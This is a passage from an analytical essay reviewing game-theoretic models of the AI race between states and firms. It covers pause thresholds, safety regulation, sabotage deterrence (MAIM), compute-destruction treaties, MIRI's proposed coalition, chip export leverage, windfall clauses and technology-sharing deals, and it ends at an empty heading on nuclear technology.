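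- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states, whoever causes it. If C is 1, a catastrophe is as far below zero as a safe win is above it.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far the better-placed state can count on winning.

In the model, a state that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe, while one that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, so its safety level, s, is 0.85. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. The surveys make 15% a reasonable guess, but 5% or 30% would be defensible too.

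If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5. For equal rivals, the lone racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%.

Equal rivals with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 then expect the following payoffs, multiplied here by 100:

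| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 50 | 57.2 | 27.5 | 6.0 |
| C = 3 | 50 | 32.7 | −2.5 | −18.5 |
| C = 10 | 50 | −53.1 | −107.5 | −104.4 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is 1 and a trust dilemma when C is 3. When C is 10, a state does better to pause even if its rival is racing, because pausing leaves some chance that the careful side will win. Because of that chance, the shared loss does not cancel here as it does in Tan's model.

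Roussel and colleagues derive four thresholds by finding the C at which racing and pausing are equally good:

- The leader pauses if the laggard pauses once C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.
- The leader pauses even if the laggard races once C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.
- The laggard pauses if the leader pauses once C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.
- The laggard pauses even if the leader races once C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1.

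Each threshold rises with the winner's advantage and with the state's own chance of losing, which is 1 − P for the leader and P for the laggard. The state that expects to lose has more to gain from racing, so it takes a greater danger to stop it. For equal rivals, the threshold for pausing alongside a pausing rival is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning, and the thresholds move apart:

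| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | any C | C above 1.4 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four worlds. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Subversion the leader pauses while the laggard races. Equal rivals are in Preemption when C is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. With a gap of 0.2 there is no Trust world. Both states race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values they are in Subversion, where the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing alone, but exposes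 both countries to a nearly 6% chance of catastrophe.

In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, Preemption peaks when one rival has a modest lead, although they write that it dominates when the rivals are nearly level. For equal rivals, a race is the only stable outcome up to a C of 1.6. At a gap of 0.13, where the leader has a 79% chance of winning, it is the only stable outcome up to a C of 3.1. At that gap, the laggard is desperate enough to race and the leader is still too insecure to let it race alone.

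A smaller prize makes restraint easier. Cutting W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds for equal rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9, which supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's emphasis on how decisive winning would be. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. This is because σ measures luck, and cutting corners improves a state's chances less when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always achieves it.

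### A pause that costs nothing

In this model both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, whatever the values of the variables. The difference for a state whose own chance of winning is P comes to

(1 − s) × [1 − W(1 − P) + C],

which is never negative. Even if C is 0, equal rivals with W at 1 get 50 each from pausing and 42.5 from racing. The reason is that pausing together delays nothing of value and leaves each side's odds as they were. Superintelligence still arrives, one of the states still wins, and the entire 15% risk disappears. Roussel and colleagues call this a moratorium, but their payoffs describe careful development that works perfectly and costs nothing. The model can therefore test whether a pause is stable. It cannot show that a pause is worth a real safety cost, because it contains none.

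If pausing meant giving up 10% of the prize, equal rivals would need a C of about 2.0 before a mutual pause became stable, compared with 1.6 when a pausing state gives up nothing. It also matters whether the regime changes each state's odds of winning. Suppose a regime closed a gap of 0.2, so that the leader's chance of winning fell from 88% to 50%. Without the regime, at a moderate C, the leader would pause while the laggard raced, and would still win 62% of the time. The leader would join the regime only if C were above about 2.2.

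The laggard may refuse even a free pause. At a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2, it expects 21 from racing against a leader that pauses anyway, and only 12 from a mutual pause. Both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but if they fail to agree, the laggard can race alone, so a mutual pause does not meet its participation condition. A leader loses its bargaining position if it is known to be frightened enough to stop by itself.

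Some other simplifications also favour the pause. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the race might continue after one state has won, in which case a careful winner could still be harmed by a careless loser. They also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more states. But they expect states to be more willing to pause if they are unsure who is ahead, as the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* were.

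### Whether governments see more danger

Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They cite the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the statement on extinction risk that leading researchers and company heads signed two months later. They also cite opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the government safety institutes set up around the same time. They conclude that a stable moratorium may be closer than most people assume.

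Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which also supplied some of the polling. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two-thirds of US adults in favour of pausing advanced AI until developers prove it safe, but other pollsters get similar results. Questions that pollsters have repeated over time show mixed trends. In 2023, YouGov found 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was down to 36% by late 2024, as MarketingProfs reported, and YouGov then found it rising again after March 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked every year since 2021 whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who say so rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026.

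Public concern was high by late 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. It is less clear how much political weight this concern carries. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues.

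The model depends on leaders' perceptions, which can differ sharply from the public's. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold this view and that even the heads of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown. President Trump has resisted one because it might give China an advantage. Rendall and colleagues see little concern in the Trump administration about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. The executive order and the Bletchley Declaration show that governments took the danger more seriously in 2023 than before, but they are poor evidence of how governments see it in 2026.

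Greater fear may also fail to raise C, because someone who becomes more worried about AI may have concluded that a catastrophe is more likely but no worse. In the model, this lowers s instead. If the risk from racing is 5%, equal rivals with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 pause together once C passes 2.9, and each pauses whatever the other does once C passes 5.2. If the risk is 30%, the thresholds are 0.6 and 21.3. A higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but makes it much harder to pause alone, because in the model a state that takes more risk also gains more speed. That link is questionable, since a government can come to believe that AI is more dangerous without believing that carelessness speeds up development.

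Roussel and colleagues also give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs to future work. Under their payoffs, such differences could change the outcome. Suppose one of two equal rivals puts C at 3 and the other at 1. The less worried state races whatever the other does. The more worried state would pause if its rival did, but it does better to race against a racing rival, so both race.

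## The view that restraint has to be enforced

A state that worries less about catastrophe than its rival may race however much the two trust each other. Writers who favour enforcement would change its payoffs by punishing anyone who breaks the rules. In the invented race in the first section, each side got 51.3 from the regime and 48 from an open race, but a successful cheat got 78.2 and left its victim with 21.4. Suppose an authority takes 30 from anyone who races. Racing is then worth 48.2 against a rival that complies, compared with 51.3 for complying, and 18 against a rival that races, compared with 21.4. Both sides therefore comply, no penalty is imposed, and each is 3.3 better off than in an open race. Any penalty above 26.9 makes complying the better choice in both cases if the authority catches every cheat. If it catches only half of them, the penalty has to be above 53.8.

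Governments can impose such penalties on companies. States have no government above them, so they would have to punish one another.

### A legal floor for companies

A law that sets the same minimum safety standard for every company lets each one spend on safety without losing business to less careful competitors. Amodei has proposed legislation for frontier companies. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) work out when a legal minimum benefits the firms that must meet it.

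The two players are business partners. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. The generalist first chooses a level of performance and a level of safety. The specialist can then raise either level but not lower it. The two firms share the revenue, which depends on the final levels, and if either firm pulls out, both get nothing. Before they start, a regulator may set a minimum safety level for the specialist, the generalist or both.

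In the simplest example, each unit of performance or safety brings in one unit of revenue, the firms split the revenue equally, and raising either level by x costs x². Without regulation, the generalist raises safety to 0.25, because going further would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason, bringing the product's safety to 0.5. Performance also reaches 0.5. Each firm earns 0.5, spends 0.125 and keeps 0.375.

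Both firms would make more money if both did more safety work, because each pays the full cost of its own work and gets only half of what that work brings in. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. The generalist foresees this and holds back too. A legal minimum can solve the problem or make it worse:

| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Generalist keeps | Specialist keeps |
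|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

Without a law, the product would reach a safety level of 0.5. If a law requires the specialist to reach at least 0.4, the generalist knows that the specialist must reach that level whatever it starts from. So the generalist does no safety work, and the specialist does just enough to comply. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe than no law would.

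With the two minimums in the last row, safety doubles and both firms earn more. Under the law, the generalist can count on the specialist to do its part. Stricter rules eventually cost more than they bring in. If the two firms share the safety work equally, a final safety level above 1.5 leaves both worse off than they would be with no law.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak minimum for the specialist can backfire whenever costs are quadratic and both firms would have invested in both safety and performance anyway. A small increase for both firms helps them both under a slightly narrower condition, which limits how strongly safety work affects the cost of performance in either direction. Both effects remain when the firms can bargain over their revenue shares. A minimum that binds only the generalist never backfires in the model.

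The narrower condition matters for an AI race, where critics of regulation complain that safety work hinders capability. If it hinders capability enough, the proof no longer applies. The model also includes no competitors or catastrophe, and its customers pay for safety. It shows how a law can make a promise believable, but rival AI developers do not share revenue, so they would have to gain by avoiding a danger that threatens them all.

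### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes how states might enforce restraint on each other. If one state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

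Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend this view against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that states could not rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. States would see the rival's project as a threat to their survival, and they would have ways to stop it. Frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

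Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They want states to agree on what would provoke sabotage, to start with mild forms of it, and to avoid protecting their projects in ways that would alarm rivals. Inspections could follow once the threat of sabotage had given states a reason to accept them.

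Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state might have nothing to lose by defying the threat, because it loses its programme whether it obeys or is sabotaged. If restraint is worth 50 to a state, a successful bid 100 and a sabotaged bid 50, the state should try even with a small chance of success. If a sabotaged bid is instead worth 20, it should try only when the chance of sabotage is below 62.5%.

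MAIM can create that difference if a state that obeys gives up only its most dangerous research, which is where Hendrycks and Khoja suggest aiming the threat. A state that avoided this research could keep the rest of its AI industry, while one that went ahead might lose data centres it used for many other things. They add that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to slow AI rather than halt it permanently.

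The red line is harder to defend. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that deterrence needs clear limits that rivals can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. Radar can detect a missile launch, but *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out that experts, who notoriously disagree, would have to judge an AI project. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

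Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months to years by most forecasts, and that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. But a state loses little by staying far from that limit, whereas AI developers would lose a great deal by avoiding automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion. Developers would therefore work close to the limit, where uncertainty about what is allowed is most dangerous.

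Sabotage could also lead to war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that most historical sabotage happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if states protected their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps at least make them more predictable.

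That answer assumes that governments would consider sabotage anyway. Some critics, including Abecassis and Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states have that much foresight. If they are right, announcing a policy of sabotage could give governments a reason for conflict that they would not otherwise have had. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks as routine work. This makes preparation likely, but it is weaker evidence about whether a president would order an attack.

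### Holding each other's data centres hostage

The 2026 scenario *AI 2040* describes a treaty with a similar threat built in. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They prohibit runaway automated AI research but keep building data centres, so if the deal collapsed, they would have far more computing power and a new race would go much faster than the one they had stopped.

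Kokotajlo explains the proposed safeguard, which he calls mutually assured compute destruction, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each side's new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the other side. The United States would also put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal broke down, each could seize or destroy the other's computing power without attacking its home territory.

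Tom Davidson argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the threat might not be credible. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because neither side wants to strike and suffer retaliation, but here the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return, and it might already have copied its improved AI systems elsewhere. By Davidson's calculation, China would go from half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth, because each country would be left with the older chips it had put into storage. The two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then these could make up most of the physical economy.

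If no one carried out the threat, the treaty would have made the race more dangerous. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion (rapid self-improvement by AI) five times as fast. A hundredfold increase by 2033 would make it 25 times as fast, and another hundredfold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast, enough to fit a year of progress into a day. One reader objected that some experiments take a week however many chips a laboratory has. The 600-fold figure is therefore doubtful, but a large stock of idle chips would still speed up progress.

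Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to be expensive, so that governments don't threaten it over tariffs. He says that if a breach isn't frightening enough to provoke destruction, the danger is smaller and ordinary diplomacy can deal with it. Suppose the punisher would lose 30 units by destroying the data centres and 100 in a disaster caused by its rival. It should then act only when it thinks the chance of disaster is above 30%. Any breach that looks less risky goes unpunished. As the economy comes to depend more on AI, the punisher loses more by acting, so a cheat can get away with more risk. The plan also depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo's greatest worry about it is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

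Davidson suggests programming reliable AI systems to destroy the data centres automatically after a breach. This would make the threat more credible, but no human could then stop destruction triggered by a false alarm. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, already sees a risk of rapid destruction during false alarms, because each side would have a valuable asset that it had to use or lose. Another option is to freeze data centre construction and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable, but points out that governments cannot make people forget an algorithm, although they can destroy chips.

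The United States, as the leading country, has the most to lose from this treaty. China would nearly catch up in computing power, and would get access to American research because both sides would publish their methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* observes that an enforced tie favours the side that is losing. Kokotajlo suspects that the United States would be the more reluctant partner, since it is ahead and may think it can safely carry on. Threatening to destroy American data centres if the United States cheats does not give it a reason to sign.

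### A coalition that shuts development down

MIRI's researchers want to stop all work on superintelligence until someone can build it safely. In 2023, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) develops the idea into a detailed treaty proposal.

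The United States and China would lead the coalition and apply the same halt at home. They would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI, and researchers could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

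Members would also restrict research on better AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a laboratory could stay within the limit and still train a system that would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start, and the halt could last for decades.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge major drawbacks. The world would go without useful new AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might expose secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They also say that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree.

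They therefore propose introducing the treaty in stages. Governments would begin with transparency and other confidence-building measures, then develop ways to verify compliance, and accept stricter limits as political support grew. This lets cautious governments start with small commitments. It also gives every developer time to improve its bargaining position before the limits apply, so a leading company or state might support the early stages and keep racing until the last one.

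Even a firm agreement between the United States and China would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Countries would have good reasons to stay out of the treaty. In an essay on those that refuse to join, MIRI explains that their companies could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance, and could hire researchers who had lost their work in member countries. Countries outside the treaty would also avoid the expense of monitoring others. Companies inside the coalition might then lobby their own governments to leave. To counter these incentives, the treaty would offer members shared computing power and technical help, and ban imports of AI services from countries that refuse to join. The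 founding members would pay for most of the early monitoring, when there would be the most outsiders to watch.

If an outsider moved towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with sanctions, then use cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable hardware. An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires members to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures of this kind. A country that left would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards.

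### Chips as leverage

Control of the chip supply would let a coalition put pressure on outsiders without attacking them. MIRI describes an unusually narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a few plants, and the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three South Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips use. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a country the coalition cut off would gradually lose the computing power it already had.

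The draft treaty's *Article VI* treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, because a shipment of chips is useful for only a few years. A country that joined, built its own chip industry and then left could go on making chips for much longer.

The United States already uses this leverage outside any treaty. Its July 2025 AI plan called for wider controls on chipmaking components and for coordination with allies, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But threatening to withhold chips works best against countries that cannot make them. China, whose membership matters most to the treaty, is trying to build every part of the supply chain itself, although MIRI describes its progress as slow. Companies that sell chips also resist controls. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls as a warning of how much resistance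 a government would face if it had to destroy far more valuable assets.

Poorly enforced controls may even make an agreement harder to reach. In a verified deal, China would have to show the United States where all its chips are. If smugglers have brought in chips that the Chinese government cannot locate, the government could not do this even if it wanted to. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

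### How a threat changes the baseline

The fine at the start of this section applied only to rivals that accepted the deal and then broke it. Each rival could still refuse the deal and get 48 from an open race. MIRI's coalition would also punish countries that never signed. The notes to *Article VI* describe being able to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join. Countries would already have that ability if there were no treaty, so part of what the coalition offers is exemption from its own threat.

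This affects whether the regime is a Pareto improvement. An actor's outside option can mean what it gets if there is no regime, or what it gets if a regime exists and it stays out. Without threats, the second may be better than the first, because an outsider enjoys safety that others pay for. A threat can push it far below. Here is an invented example with a coalition and one outsider:

| | Coalition | Outsider |
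|---|---|---|
| There is no regime | 50 | 40 |
| The outsider stays out, with no punishment | 54 | 45 |
| The outsider stays out, with punishment | 48 | 25 |
| The outsider joins | 66 | 35 |

Without a threat, the outsider stays out and gets 45. If the coalition is certain to punish it for staying out, it joins and gets 35 instead of 25. Both sides now prefer the regime to the alternative they face, so the participation condition holds. But the outsider gets 5 less than if nobody had proposed a regime, so the regime is not a Pareto improvement over having no regime, even though every country signed willingly in the narrow sense.

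The threat also changes the terms if the two sides bargain over how to share the total of 101. Without a threat, the coalition's outside option is 54 and the outsider's is 45, so a deal adds 2 and the Nash bargaining solution gives them 55 and 46. With the threat, the outside options fall to 48 and 25, and they get 62 and 39. The coalition gains 7 at the outsider's expense without carrying out any punishment, and the outsider again ends up below 40.

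Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute this choice of baseline. When Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", they replied that a bid for total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive, and that stopping one is self-defence. If states would sabotage dangerous projects even without a regime, the outsider already faces the danger of attack, and 40 overstates what it would have had. Some of the 40 may also come from exposing everyone else to a catastrophe, and a country may have no right to compensation for losing that. This reply is good in the case of a state racing towards superintelligence, but weaker for a country that wants only cheap chips or ordinary AI exports, because MIRI's import bans and chip controls would hurt that country too.

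The coalition also has to convince the outsider that it would carry out the punishment. In this example, punishing lowers the coalition's payoff from 54 to 48. The outsider will join only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 50%. If it stays out and the coalition does punish it, both end up worse off than with no regime. The coalition could instead pay the outsider 11 to join, leaving itself with 55 and the outsider with 46. Both would then be better off than if there were no regime, or if the outsider stayed out unpunished.

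## The view that restraint has to be paid for

Some writers favour payments like the coalition's 11 in the last example. They expect some powerful actors to lose from restraint even when the group as a whole gains, and would use part of the gain to compensate those actors.

The leading actor is the most likely to lose from restraint. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that US models will stay about seven months ahead of China's, and notes that a state's incentives to sign may be sensitive to the size of the gap. Equal rivals can split the gains evenly, but when one is ahead, they may have to arrange the division deliberately.

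### A leader with an 80% chance of winning

In the first section's invented race, the prizes were 100 and 20, and the regime cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5% at a cost of 10% of all value. Suppose that one side now has an 80% chance of coming first. Racing then gives:

- the leader 0.80 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 67.2
- the laggard 0.80 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20) = 28.8

The regime still raises the total from 96 to 102.6, but whether both sides want it depends on how it divides that total.

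| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Open race | 67.2 | 28.8 |
| Regime with an equal split | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Regime that keeps the odds at 80/20 | 71.8 | 30.8 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 70.5 | 32.1 |

The leader refuses an equal split, which would leave it 15.9 worse off. If the regime slows both sides in proportion and the odds stay at 80/20, both gain without either having to compensate the other. Both would accept any regime that left the leader's chance of winning between about 73% and 83%.

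If the two can also transfer money freely, the Nash bargaining solution gives each side 3.3 more than racing does. Starting from an equal split, the laggard would have to pay the leader 19.2 to reach that solution. The laggard pays because the regime has improved its position at the leader's expense, whereas people tend to picture a rich leader buying off a poorer rival.

Each percentage point by which the leader's estimate of its own chances exceeds the laggard's estimate adds 0.64 to the total the two expect from racing. A gap of more than about 10 points is enough to push that total above 102.6, and then no division satisfies both.

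Keeping the odds fixed is also harder than freezing capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that is assumed to preserve each country's share of strategic control. In its illustrative figures, each side gets 2.5 from pausing together and 1.0 from racing, so neither would accept inspections that reduced its payoff from the pause by more than 1.5, even though the pause depends on them. But both countries go on installing chips during the pause. If the follower resumed work in secret at the start, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. Two years later it would need less than six, even though the visible gap had not changed.

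Whether the leader needs compensation to join depends on how much it wants to dominate. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study treaties that rely on devices built into AI chips. They value an equal agreement at 1, winning a race at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a leader joins without compensation if its chance of winning is below 74%. If its chance is 80%, the race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so the leader refuses, though it would join if the risk rose above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could make up the difference with concessions.

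The figure of 1.5 rests on the assumption that governments care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. If a government valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, Aarne and Petrie would put the value of winning between 2 and 10. Even at 2, the race is worth 1.44 to this leader, so the laggard would have to offer a lot.

### Giving away the winner's profits

A windfall clause is a company's promise to donate a large share of any extreme profits it makes from AI. FHI, the Oxford institute behind *Racing to the Precipice*, designed it for an unlikely but very disruptive windfall and suggested the money could help people who lose their jobs.

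Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask whether such a promise would also make the race safer. They start from the *Racing to the Precipice* model, in which enmity, e, lowers what a firm gets if a rival wins safely. The winner now donates a share τ of the prize. Let v be what the whole prize is worth to a firm if it goes to good causes. With the winner's safety at s, the expected payoffs are:

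- for the winner, s × [(1 − τ) + τv]
- for each loser, s × [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τv]

The difference between winning and losing is s × (1 − τ)e. A bigger pledge shrinks it, so firms have less reason to cut corners.

For example, suppose that two firms know each other's capabilities, e is 0.5 and one firm leads by 0.25. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.5, while the other firm expects 0.25. If v is 0.6, a pledge of 62.5% is just enough to make the leader choose full safety. The leader then expects 0.75 and the other firm about 0.56. The leader expects more than it did without the clause, even though it gives away most of its prize, because it no longer has a 50% chance of destroying that prize.

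Firms could also sign before anyone knows who is ahead. If they pledge the entire prize, nobody gains by winning, the winner develops AI safely, and every firm gets v. Each firm therefore signs if v is at least what it expects from the race. With μ, the upper limit on capability, at 2, the formulas of Bova and colleagues give:

| Race without a clause | Chance of disaster | Lowest v at which firms sign |
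|---|---|---|
| Two firms, e = 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Two firms, e = 1 | 42% | 0.29 |
| Five firms, e = 1 | 67% | 0.07 |

The range of acceptable deals widens as the race becomes more dangerous, because firms have less to lose by giving up the prize. In the last case, a firm would sign even if it considered the donations nearly worthless. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined, so that firms don't wait for others to sign first.

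Bova and colleagues also argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, but their formulas support this less well than they suggest. In the first race in the table, v is 0.6 and the pledge is the entire prize. The leader gets 0.6 with the clause. Without it, the leader would expect twice its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so it would prefer no clause if its lead is above 0.3, which happens in about 72% of such races. It might still accept a smaller pledge, and Bova and colleagues expect it to ask for one. But a leader that is ahead by e or more would develop safely anyway, so it would gain nothing from any clause.

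Who controls the donated money also matters. *A windfall clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* criticises a version that would move profits from shareholders to the chief executive. That would increase the prize for the person who decides how fast the company develops AI.

### Paying the laggard in technology

A leading state could offer its rival knowledge in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a deal, based on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

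In the model, one of two states starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs money, may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. Each discovery brings ordinary economic benefits and has the same small chance of producing transformative AI, which permanently benefits the first state to reach it and permanently harms the other.

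Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

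Whether the deal works can depend on how far behind the laggard is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the gap is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to stop, and if it is three or more, the leader is too secure in its lead to share. They call this the Goldilocks effect, and it arises when ordinary discoveries are so valuable that even a distant laggard would keep doing research.

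Higher stakes can make such a deal easier. In the same example, the loss per period from coming second is four times the cost of research. If that loss is lowered to equal the cost of research, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

Cash payments can fail where sharing technology works. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the laggard falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard expects this and plans to start racing again before that point. The leader expects that and plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. If the leader shares technology instead, the gap stays constant, and the laggard can always threaten to resume the race. Stafford and Trager find that cash deals fail this way when discoveries come quickly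 but transformative AI is a long way off, though in other cases only cash works.

Some technology deals survive even if the leader cannot observe the laggard's research, for instance when accidents are likely or severe enough to deter the laggard. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule. But after a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing to share when a transfer is due, and the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating.

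The assumption that every discovery is equally likely to be the decisive one matters because it keeps the two states from knowing when transformative AI is close. If they could tell that it was one or two steps away, the laggard would expect few further payments and have more reason to break the deal. The leader keeps the last discovery for itself, so the laggard has to accept permanent second place in return for the payments it received earlier.

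### What happened with nuclear technology

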